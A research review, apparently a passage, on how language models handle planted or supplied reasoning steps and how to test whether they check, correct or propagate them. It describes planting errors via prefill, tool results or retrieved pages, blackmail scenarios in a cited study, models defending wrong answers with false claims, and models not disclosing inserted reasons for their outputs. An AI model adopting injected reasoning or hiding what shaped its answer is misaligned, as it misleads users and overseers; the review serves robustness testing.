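# Making language models check supplied reasoning instead of adopting it

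## What supplied reasoning is and why models follow it

Large language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. These steps tend to help. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The steps raised its accuracy on seven of them, with the largest gain on algebra word problems, from 28% to 43%.

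A chain of thought is ordinary text, so someone other than the model can write part of it. Supplied reasoning means steps, right or wrong, that a model receives and did not generate in that run. Compliance is how often the model's answer follows those steps. The practical problem is to get a model to check supplied steps before it builds on them, without losing the benefit of the good ones.

Suppose a problem says that a buyer has 5 apples and gets 3 more, and asks for the total. The supplied step says that she buys 7 more, so the total is 5 + 7 = 12. A model that has to continue from this step may repair the error by writing that the problem gives 3, not 7, and returning to 8. It may bypass the error by answering 8 without mentioning the 7. Or it may propagate the error and answer 12. The example comes from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, in which Jia and Mu (2026) altered single steps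 in models' correct solutions and made the models continue.

### Why a model continues what it finds

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, it computes a probability for every candidate based on all the text so far, including the instructions, the question and any answer written so far. It picks one, appends it and starts again. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) points out that the model cannot take back an appended token, and that every later choice depends on it. The computation works the same way on a token that somebody typed in. Markers in the text separate the user's part from the model's, but text that someone else inserts into the model's part looks like the model's own.

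After "5 + 7 =", the most likely continuation is 12. But the model can still see the question, which has a 3 where the chain has a 7, and a capable model may get 8 directly from it. Which answer it gives depends partly on how much it needs the chain. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and compared the answers. The chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems.

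Training encourages models to continue the text they are given. Developers first train a model to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes the usual procedure, teacher forcing, in which the model always sees the correct beginning of a text and learns to predict what follows, so it gets little practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

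*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how earlier errors in a model's history affect its later accuracy. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, a task simple enough that most models made almost no errors on the first step. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, did worse after a faulty one.

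One explanation is that a model produces the most likely continuation of its context, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with more wrong sums. The same tendency lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, so nobody would want to train it away entirely.

A wrong draft can influence a model's answer even when the model doesn't copy it. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Answers to this puzzle have a tree structure, so the difference between two answers can be measured by counting the edits that turn one into the other. After reading a wrong draft, open-weight models (those whose developers publish the parameters) wrote answers closer in structure to that draft than the answers they wrote from scratch, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong.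 The paper also tested closed models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only on competition mathematics, and there wrong drafts did much less damage.

### Three ways of training a model further

Most remedies change what a model learns after the first stage of training, and three methods come up again and again.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example questions with good outputs and adjust the model to make each token of those outputs more probable. If the examples contain only solutions without mistakes, the model learns little about what to write after a wrong step. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) attributes models' failure to correct their own output to the scarcity of corrections in such data.

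In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. In mathematics, the rule is often a program that compares the final answer with the known one. An attempt that makes a mistake and then corrects it can also earn the reward, so this method can teach recovery without anyone writing an example.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, usually by supervised fine-tuning. It can transfer a strong model's reasoning with little compute, but it can also transfer faults. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found that students inherited a teacher's weakness at recovering from distractions, even when trained only on correct solutions.

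Reinforcement learning is relevant to an old argument about whether errors must accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p^t, which at 99% per step drops below one half by step 69. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that real outputs do not follow this pattern because models routinely revise earlier text. Sinha and colleagues found an exception to their own result in Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each reply. These models held steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

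They suggest that training may have shifted the models from plausible continuation towards success at the task, or that the models may have escaped because the setup removed their old thinking from the history, so each turn began afresh. If the second reason is right, a model that finds the wrong step inside its current thinking would have no protection. The reasoning models in *Contextual Drag* did perform worse when the faulty text was a worked solution to the same problem they were solving, so thinking first is probably not enough.

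### Where the steps come from

The most obvious source of a wrong step is the model itself. Its own steps aren't strictly supplied reasoning, but once written they affect later tokens in the same way. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes gave a wrong answer and then defended it with false claims. Asked separately, the two models could identify 67% and 87% of those mistakes, so while continuing their own text they made many errors that they could otherwise recognize. Those models are now old, but a more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that when 15% of the earlier statements in a long answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were correct. Hard material could also produce this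 correlation, but the researchers edited the earlier text directly as well and found that its correctness affected what followed.

A prefill is text placed at the start of or inside the model's own output. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written for older Claude models, recommends it for enforcing a format or skipping a preamble, and explains that the reply continues from where the supplied text stops. Prefilling is also the most direct way to plant a step, because "she buys 7 more" then appears as the model's own words. Anyone can prefill an open-weight model, including inside its thinking. This is harder with the newest closed models. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software maker's release note, Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefill. Anthropic also returns Claude's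 reasoning to programmers only in encrypted form. Most experiments with planted thinking therefore use open-weight models, and their results may not hold for the newest closed ones.

Reasoning steps also come from other models. A program may split a job among several models and pass their partial work to a main one. A user may switch models halfway through a task, in which case the new model receives the whole record, including failed attempts.

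Users bring their own attempts, such as a student who asks for help with a sum that already contains a mistake. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to graduate-level science questions into conversations with seven open-weight models, either as the user's answers or as the model's own earlier replies. More than 75% of the wrong answers the models then chose repeated an error from the conversation. The experimenters had picked the planted errors at random from the available options, so the models weren't just making mistakes they favoured anyway.

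The last common route is through tools. Models now run code, search for documents and read the results while reasoning. A tool can mislead a model even when it works correctly. If a model enters 5 + 7 when the problem calls for a different calculation, the calculator will return 12, and that figure will seem reliable because it came from a calculator.

Nearly all of these faults are accidents. Someone can also write steps in order to mislead, for example in a web page that a model will retrieve. This is a harder case because the attacker can try different wordings and keep the one that works. It is not obvious which wording will work best. In Jia and Mu's tests on one open-weight model, flatly asserting a wrong answer inside the reasoning chain was the most damaging of five text edits, and led to a wrong answer in 31% of cases on a broad knowledge test. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity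 Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, presented wrong answers as the view of several other models, and found that these were less persuasive when expressed with certainty than when stated plainly. The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in where the wrong answer appears, among other things, but neither gives a defender a simple sign of bad faith to look for.

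### Why a model should not ignore supplied steps

Training a model to disregard every step it did not write would stop all propagation, but the model would also ignore correct steps, such as 5 + 3 = 8. People also need to be able to guide a model's reasoning. Li and Goyal give the example of a human overseer who steers a model off an unsafe path.

Stronger models can guide weaker ones in the same way. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models the reasoning of better ones. The weakest of the four solved about 16% of a set of competition mathematics problems alone, while the models that supplied the reasoning solved 70% to 84%. When given complete chains of reasoning, the small models scored on average within 0.2 percentage points of the models that wrote them. Much of that could be copying, since a complete chain usually states the answer.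 But when the small models received only part of a chain and could continue reasoning, 88% of their first successes on these problems came before the answer had appeared in the supplied text.

This help has limits. Li and Goyal define guidability as a model's ability to continue a stronger model's correct partial reasoning and solve problems beyond its own reach. They tested it only on questions that the tested model solved at most once in eight tries, and the open-weight models seldom solved the mathematics questions this way.

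The best evidence on closed models comes from coding. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a software repair and another from the same family, Claude or GPT, finish it. The second model received either the full record of the first model's work or only the files as the first model left them. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed the tests.

| Model that finishes | Model that began | Finisher working alone | With the full record | With the files only |
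|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (weaker) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6 | 81.0 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (stronger) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (stronger) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |

The weaker models did better when given the stronger model's reasoning, while the stronger models did worse when given the weaker model's. The stronger models recovered part of the loss when the researchers removed that reasoning. Some of the remaining loss may come from bad edits in the files.

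### The two errors

A designer therefore has to keep the model from adopting wrong steps and from rejecting right ones. Hussain and Nielbo measure both errors by first having the model answer every question alone. They then present a wrong answer to each question it got right, and define resistance as the share of these questions on which the model keeps its own answer. For the questions it got wrong, they present the correct answer and define receptivity as the share on which the model accepts it. They worked with supplied answers, mostly bare ones, but the definitions also apply to supplied steps. A model that gets 8 apples alone and keeps that answer after reading the faulty step adds to its resistance. A model that misreads the problem, gets 12, and changes its answer to 8 after reading a correct step adds to its receptivity.

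A model that never adopts supplied reasoning scores 100% on resistance and zero on receptivity, and one that always adopts it scores the reverse. A test that supplies only wrong steps would give the first model full marks and could not distinguish it from a model that judges each step on its merits, because the two behave differently only when the supplied step is right.

How much of one quantity to give up for the other depends on who is supplying the steps, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let a be the share of questions that the model gets right alone, and q the share of supplied answers that are right. Assume that q is the same on easy and hard questions, and that a model never abandons a correct answer when the supplied one agrees with it. Overall accuracy is then

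a × [q + (1 − q) × resistance] + (1 − a) × q × receptivity.

A remedy that raises resistance by one point and lowers receptivity by one point gains a × (1 − q) and loses (1 − a) × q. The net effect is positive only if a is larger than q, that is, if the model is right more often than its source. A remedy that protects a strong model from a weak source would therefore make a weak model worse at learning from a strong source.

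## How to test whether a model adopts wrong steps

Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023, on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. The assistant first answered a multiple-choice question with a chain of thought, usually three to six sentences long. A second model then rewrote one of those sentences to contain a mistake, using at most 30 tokens. The researchers replaced the original sentence with the rewritten one, deleted everything after it and let the assistant write the rest of the chain again. Then they asked it for the most likely answer.

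In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. The task was to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four, which is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The second model changed the 24% to 20%. The assistant used the changed figure and calculated 20% of 30% as 6%. Since 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%.

The researchers measured how often the final answer stayed the same. Averaged over the places where the mistake could go, about half of the answers changed on algebra word problems and 7% on easy science questions. The researchers wanted to know whether the written chain determines the answer, so they treated a changed answer as evidence that it does. But if the goal is for a model to check supplied steps, a change from a right answer to a wrong one is a failure. The 2023 score does not isolate those changes, because it compares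 the new answer with the old one whether or not the old one was right.

Newer tests have more parts:

1. Choose problems that the model solves without help, and record the chain of thought it writes for each.
2. Cut the chain at a set point and discard the rest.
3. Put a wrong step at the cut.
4. Let the model continue several times from the same text.
5. Score the final answers.
6. Repeat the test with correct steps in place of the wrong ones.

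von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, carried out a procedure of this kind on nine open-weight reasoning models and collected nearly three million continuations.

### Choosing the problems

If a model cannot solve a problem alone, its wrong answer is weak evidence that it adopted the inserted step. Von Recum and colleagues therefore kept only problems that all nine of their models had solved: 600 from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 from logic. Every model was tested on the same problems, but this limited the 32-billion-parameter models to problems that the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could also solve. The limit probably makes the large models look more resistant to wrong steps than they are, since Jia and Mu found that models propagate planted errors far more often on tasks that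 are hard for them.

One correct answer is also weak evidence that a model can solve a problem. If a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will guess another 10% correctly, so one in seven of its correct answers is a lucky guess. If its answer to one of those questions later changes, the experimenter will blame the inserted step for what may be chance. Requiring four correct answers in four separate attempts reduces the chance of passing a question by pure guessing from 25% to 0.4%.

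A model can guess the right answer even when a problem isn't multiple choice. In the mathematics problems that von Recum and colleagues collected, the 20 most common answers accounted for 53% of all answers. They kept at most 20 problems for any one answer, so that a model could not do well by guessing common answers.

### Writing the wrong step

The simplest errors come from fixed rules. For mathematics, Jia and Mu changed a number, such as 2 to 7, or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. For other questions, they edited the text to assert a wrong answer with confidence, rule out the right one, reverse a conclusion, add a misleading analogy or deny a factual claim. Rules take little effort to apply and are easy to repeat, but the errors can look crude.

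A language model can write an error that fits the problem better, but someone has to check that it is an error. Lanham and colleagues judged that the model they used to write mistakes produced a plausible one at least 80% of the time. If 20% of the edits were harmless and the tested model adopted half of the real errors, the experimenter would record 40% adoption instead of 50%.

In an example printed by von Recum and colleagues, the supposedly wrong step is correct. The problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. In the step, another model writes that the new number is 500 plus the original, and that this is 12 less than nine times the original. This restates the problem and leads to the correct answer, 64, so a model that builds on it has not recovered from an error. We can't tell from one example how common such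 cases are, but if there are many, the measured recovery rate is too high.

The source of the error can also change the result. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports experiments that replaced sentences in a model's reasoning in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or blow the whistle. Sentences written by hand, by other models or by the same model in another context had little effect, and the model often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Sentences resampled from the model at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets removed the behaviour altogether.

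If calculations behave like these decisions, a test that uses errors the model didn't make will overstate how well it handles its own. Collecting the model's own mistakes would avoid this, but the test requires problems that the model reliably solves, and it seldom makes mistakes on those.

The length of the error also matters. Lanham and colleagues altered one sentence, and von Recum and colleagues altered one step, so it is fairly clear what the model is responding to. A longer passage gives the model more false material to build on, but also more chances to detect a contradiction. Longer passages are also more likely to state an answer.

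### Where to cut, and what to ask for afterwards

Von Recum and colleagues cut each chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length in characters, moving each cut to the nearest break between steps. Each model continued only from its own chain. Jia and Mu made their cuts at 25%, 50% and 75%.

The test needs to cut the chain at several points, because a wrong step inserted early tests something different from one inserted late. Near the end of a chain, the model has usually stated its answer, as Lanham and colleagues noted about the chains in their study. A model given a wrong step at the 90% mark may therefore repeat a number from earlier in the chain. At the 10% mark, it has little to use except the question.

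After the wrong step, the experimenter can let the model continue reasoning or make it answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues asked for immediate answers when they cut chains of reasoning short. An immediate answer shows what the model takes from the text it was given, but the model cannot correct the step in writing first.

A tester can also show the model a complete altered chain and ask for the answer in a new turn. Jia and Mu avoid this because the model may then solve the problem again from the question, and a correct answer would not show how much the chain constrained it. They instead make the model continue directly from the wrong step. The model can still look back at the question and start over, but a reader can check the continuation for a correction.

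The test should match how the model will be used. Receiving a colleague's finished solution is much like reading a complete chain of reasoning in a new turn. But when a model gets a wrong tool result in the middle of its thinking, it has to continue from that result.

### Scoring several continuations

Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same altered chain can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each altered chain and counted the number K that reached the correct answer. They defined three criteria:

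- at-least-once robust: K is 1 or more
- majority robust: K is 5 or more
- all robust: K is 8

They rely mainly on the majority criterion because an occasional unlucky sample affects it less.

The same model can have very different success rates under these criteria. If each continuation succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − (1 − p)^8, and the chance of eight is p^8. The chance of at least five is the sum of C(8, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(8 − k) for k from 5 to 8, where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the eight continuations. At p = 0.8, the chance of at least five successes is 0.94 and the chance of eight is 0.17.

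| Chance of success per continuation | At least one correct | At least five correct | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

A model that fails one run in five passes the majority criterion over eight runs 94% of the time. The share of correct continuations is a better measure for someone who runs the model once per problem, because they will see those failures. The at-least-once criterion suits a system that samples several attempts and has a reliable verifier to pick the right one. Requiring all eight runs to be correct makes sense where a single failure would have serious consequences.

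A correct answer may be a repair or a bypass, and wrong answers need sorting by cause too. In the apple problem, an answer of 12 follows from the planted 7 and counts towards compliance, while an answer of 9 is wrong for some other reason.

Multiple-choice questions can hide the fact that a model has adopted an error. Lanham and colleagues noticed that when a faulty chain leads to a number that is not on the list, the model often picks the nearest option. In the Huhulian example, the option nearest to the faulty result of 6% was 7.2%, the correct answer. If the model had picked it, the test would have counted its answer as unchanged even though the model had followed the faulty reasoning to the end.

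### Adding correct steps

The experimenter has to insert correct steps as well as wrong ones, matched in author, length and position, because a model that rejects wrong steps may be ignoring all supplied steps rather than recognising the errors. Li and Goyal ran both kinds of test on 15 open-weight models, using misleading reasoning in one and helpful reasoning in the other.

The tester has to insert correct steps into two sets of problems. One set contains problems that the model solves alone, where correct steps show how much accuracy is lost from the insertion itself. Suppose that a model succeeds in 98% of continuations from its own untouched chain, 95% after a correct step from another writer, and 80% after a wrong step from that writer. The insertion then accounts for 3 points of the 18-point loss, and the error accounts for 15. Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording a chain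 without changing its content lowered accuracy more consistently than any of their other edits, including the false steps.

Testing whether the model accepts help requires problems that the model fails on its own, as do tests of guidability and receptivity. In all these tests, a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the model needs help, because it may succeed on a second try without any.

### When the supplied text states an answer

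Many textbook-style solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Altering the last part of such a solution often changes this line, while altering an earlier part leaves it intact. Garcia (2026) showed in *The Last Word Often Wins* that this difference can badly distort a test.

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, 500 grade-school word problems with complete solutions. When the solutions were correct, the model answered 97% of the problems correctly. Garcia then changed only the last line of each solution to state a wrong answer, leaving the reasoning steps correct. Accuracy fell to 28%, and the model gave that wrong answer in 63% of the trials.

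The model scored only 6% when given the question without any steps, so it was not abandoning answers it could reach alone. It depended on the supplied text either way, mostly on the last line. It could make some use of the steps, since it reached 58% in a separate run on 200 problems where the solution had no answer line.

In another experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the answer line separately, with 300 problems for each combination. The table gives the percentage that the same model answered correctly.

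| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong steps | 95 | 2 |

With a correct answer line, spoiling the steps cost only 5 points. With correct steps, spoiling the answer line cost 60.

Spoiling each third of a solution in turn can mislead an experimenter who overlooks the answer line. On 100 of Garcia's problems, spoiling the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy, while spoiling the last third reduced it from 97% to 21%. But when Garcia removed the answer line from 300 solutions, spoiling the last third reduced accuracy by 4 points instead of 76. The early errors had done no damage because the model could still read the correct answer, so the first result doesn't show that the model is robust to early errors or that the important reasoning happens at the end.

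Whether a model follows a wrong answer depends partly on where the answer appears. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of 100 trials when it was the last step, and in 2% when it was in a header before the question.

Garcia also reran a procedure modelled on the 2023 test, without access to the original code or data, and found that removing the answer line reversed the conclusion about which part of the chain matters most. This finding counts less against the original test because Garcia corrupted parts of finished solutions, whereas Lanham and colleagues deleted everything after the mistake and had the model write it again, so no old answer line remained below the error. Deleting and regenerating the later steps avoids much of the problem, except when the inserted step itself states an answer, as in Jia and Mu's confident assertions. Results from such edits should be kept separate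 from results for altered numbers.

The effect weakens in larger models, though not evenly. Given the same form of wrong ending, Qwen 2.5 models followed it in 59% of trials at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. But Qwen3-14B, from a newer generation, followed it in 48% of trials. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a stronger form of the ending in all 200 trials. Garcia tested no closed models and none with more than 32 billion parameters.

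Garcia recommends three controls:

- Compare accuracy with the supplied steps to accuracy with the question alone. Unless the steps give a significant improvement, the model may be bypassing them, and its survival of an error proves nothing.
- Record where the supplied solutions state their final answer.
- Alter the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the solutions end in an answer line, the experimenter should repeat the test with a neutral sentence in its place. The experimenter should try out that sentence first, because its wording can cause errors. When Garcia used one about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put the wrong sign on 94 of 100 answers. A sentence saying that the calculation above gives the result did less harm, but accuracy was still well below its level with the answer line.

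The question-only control is compatible with the rule that a model must be able to solve the problems alone. Both conditions hold for problems that the model solves when it writes out its own steps but fails when it has to answer at once. The model needs a chain of thought on these problems and can produce a good one, so a wrong supplied step can lead it to a wrong answer, but it can also correct the step.

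### Altering only the result of a trace

Models that can do their own reasoning before answering may also adopt a wrong result they are given. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, call this "compromising thought". They took reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and changed only digits in the end results of calculations. They then gave several reasoning models the question and the altered trace, and told each model that the trace was its previous thought. They counted only cases where the model had first solved the problem on its own.

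One problem was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, which equals 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit of the product, turning 388 into 389. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication and reached the final addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082. Both numbers were right, but the model gave the altered product as their sum, which is too large by exactly one million.

Cui and colleagues measure the effect with a compromising rate. If they altered T digits and the model's answer repeats C of them, the rate is T / (2T − C). It is 0.5 when the model repeats none of the altered digits and 1 when it repeats them all. The scale is awkward because a model that repeats one of two altered digits scores 0.67, and because they assign a score of 2 when the answer has more wrong digits than they altered. The share C / T would be easier to interpret.

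On six word problems with one altered digit each, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, which means full resistance. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. DeepSeek-R1 stopped without an answer on three of the six problems, so its score apparently covers only the other three. A test needs a rule for such cases, since a model that gives no answer has neither adopted the error nor recovered from it.

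The models caught the tampering more often when the researchers altered more digits, possibly because the resulting errors were larger. An error of one million in that product is less than one part in a hundred million, so a rough estimate would not reveal it. A good test should therefore include both small and large errors. Some models also reasoned less when given the altered traces, in some cases for less than half as long as on the original problem, which suggests that they checked the supplied result only briefly.

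This study is too small to establish how often reasoning models do this, and its models date from early 2025 or before. Cui and colleagues also put the altered trace in the prompt, not in the model's own thinking, and described it as the model's previous thought, which was false for every model except DeepSeek-R1. Still, these models did worse than those tested by von Recum and colleagues, which mostly recovered from a false step inside their own chains. One plausible reason is that Cui and colleagues supplied a finished result, which a model can adopt without further work.

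### Leaked answers and visible insertions

Correct steps that state the answer also spoil the test, because the model can copy the answer. It is safest to cut off the correct reasoning before its answer first appears, and the wrong reasoning at a comparable point. A program can search for the answer, but it can give false matches when the answer is a short number. If the answer is 8, for example, an 8 may appear in a step about something else.

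When testing wrong steps, the experimenter can leave out the final answer from the start, so that the tested model cannot copy it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a prompt for this purpose. It instructs GPT-5 to write the opening of a natural train of thought, make an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible calculation, and stop there without hinting at the error or giving an answer.

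The last problem is that a model may react to the insertion rather than to the error. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step from another model, a 14-billion-parameter model responded with "Wait", checked the step, declared it correct and went on. It would have checked a wrong step in the same place too, but it might not check its own mistakes, because they are written in its usual style. Comparing the responses to correct and wrong insertions shows whether the model can tell them apart, but not whether it would have checked a step that looked like its own.

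## Telling a corrected step from an ignored one

A model that still answers 8 in the apple problem may have checked and corrected the planted step, or ignored it. A test that scores only final answers gives both cases the same score.

A model is robust to a wrong step if its answer is still right. Its written reasoning is faithful if the answer depends on that reasoning in the way a reader would assume. A model that carries the error forward and answers 12 is faithful, because it did add 5 and 7, but it isn't robust. A model that ignores the error and still answers correctly is robust but not faithful, because its written steps don't explain its answer. A model that corrects the error in its written reasoning is both, and the reader can see which step it rejected and why.

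Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguished open from silent recovery in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They took correct solutions to mathematical word problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, with 300 solutions per model from each of four problem sets. They changed a number in each solution, checked by hand that using it would lead to a wrong answer, and had the model continue. Then they read the continuations to see whether the model named the error.

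Open and silent recovery probably do not come from one ability, because making errors easier to notice did not increase both. When the researchers made the error larger, adding 101 to a number instead of 1, all three models recovered more often. But GPT-4 made more open recoveries and fewer silent ones, while Claude 3 Opus made many more silent recoveries and slightly fewer open ones. The final answers alone would have shown the same improvement in both models.

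### How often models repair, bypass and propagate

Jia and Mu give the most detailed counts. They labelled 21,238 continuations by Gemma 2 9B, 7,791 by Llama 3.1 8B and 1,603 by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from grade-school mathematics, a broad knowledge test and a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Each model had first solved them in several written steps. A keyword rule sorted the clear cases, and Claude Haiku, a closed model, judged the rest. All figures in the table are percentages.

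| Model | Questions | Accuracy alone | Bypass | Repair | Propagate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Grade-school mathematics | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Broad knowledge | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Hard reasoning | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grade-school mathematics | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad knowledge | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
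| Llama 3.1 8B | Hard reasoning | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | Grade-school mathematics | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | Broad knowledge | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | Hard reasoning | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

In grade-school mathematics, Gemma almost never followed an error in the supplied reasoning, but it almost never openly corrected one either. It could usually reach the answer without the altered step. On harder questions, it needed the supplied reasoning more and followed errors more often.

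The mathematics questions had altered numbers and the others had altered text, so the type of edit could have caused the difference. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. Gemma propagated 6.5% of text errors in grade-school mathematics, still far fewer than on the other sets. When they altered numbers in multistep arithmetic, one of the hard reasoning tasks, propagation rose to 64.5%. The size of the numerical error made little difference, as adding 1 to a number was about as harmful as doubling it.

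Propagation also varied by subject within the knowledge test, even though every question had four options and the edits were the same. It ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts", though the second figure rests on only 54 continuations. In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for nearly all the explained variation. The type of edit can still matter a great deal on a particular task. In multistep arithmetic, text errors propagated 18.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for altered numbers.

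The distilled model propagated fewer errors than the other two, perhaps because it was trained in reasoning. But the researchers altered only the solution it wrote after its thinking. If the thinking remained in its context, the model could have found the correct answer there. The model may propagate more errors when someone plants them in the thinking itself.

### Who decides what counts as a repair

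A wrong final answer is usually easy to identify, but it is harder to tell whether a model repaired a faulty step or bypassed it. Jia and Mu gave Claude Haiku four different sets of instructions for judging the 15,336 Gemma continuations with correct answers. The share it labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions.

One planted step states that "not(True)" evaluates to True. The model then uses the correct value, False, without commenting on the error, and reaches the right answer. Under the main instructions, this counted as an implicit correction, but two human annotators counted it as a bypass. They labelled 500 continuations independently and agreed on 97.4%. Of 119 continuations originally labelled as repairs, the annotators moved 86 to bypass. The sample contained extra disputed cases, so the same proportion won't apply to the whole table, but the table's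 repair figures are probably too high.

The propagation figures are more reliable, but they also contain errors. On a small random sample of hard reasoning tasks, the annotators found 24% propagation, compared with 44% under the original labels. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers wrong when the answer was a word or an option letter. Even so, propagation was higher than on the other two sets.

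Jia and Mu also tried to identify bypasses from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their classifier agreed with the language-model judge on 79.4% of cases. On a small set labelled by humans, it scored 66.7%, compared with 60.6% for calling every case a bypass, so it can't yet replace reading the continuations.

### Why an answer can survive without a visible correction

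Silent recovery is also common in models trained to reason at length. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family left a planted error in place but still gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases on grade-school mathematics. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. The paper hypothesizes that the models detect and correct the error internally. It also names two rival explanations, neither of which requires the model to check the planted step: a model may remember the answer to a public test question, or it may ignore the faulty chain and solve the problem again when it writes the final answer.

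The model may also have settled on its answer before it reaches the step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied the ordinary reasoning of nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they used internal activations to estimate whether the model had already committed to the correct answer, and compared that estimate with what the text had stated so far. In 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatches they found, the estimate had stopped changing while the model kept writing. Only 5.2% looked like silent error correction. When they replaced the text of steps that fell only into the first group, accuracy was essentially unchanged.

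A wrong step planted in such a stretch might do no damage even if the model could not detect errors. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that Gemma propagated 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through a chain and 22.5% of those planted three quarters of the way through. Part of that drop, though, occurs simply because fewer steps remain to build on a late error.

### Influence that the model does not report

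One way to tell might be to ask the model why it gave its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with three open-weight reasoning models in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They used 50 requests for lists in which the models nearly always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's thinking that told it to leave that item out, giving either a hateful reason (the model hates humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name). They sampled each request 100 times per model with each type of reason, and afterwards asked why the item was missing.

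| Model | Still named the item, hateful reason | Still named it, plausible reason | Disclosed the hateful reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

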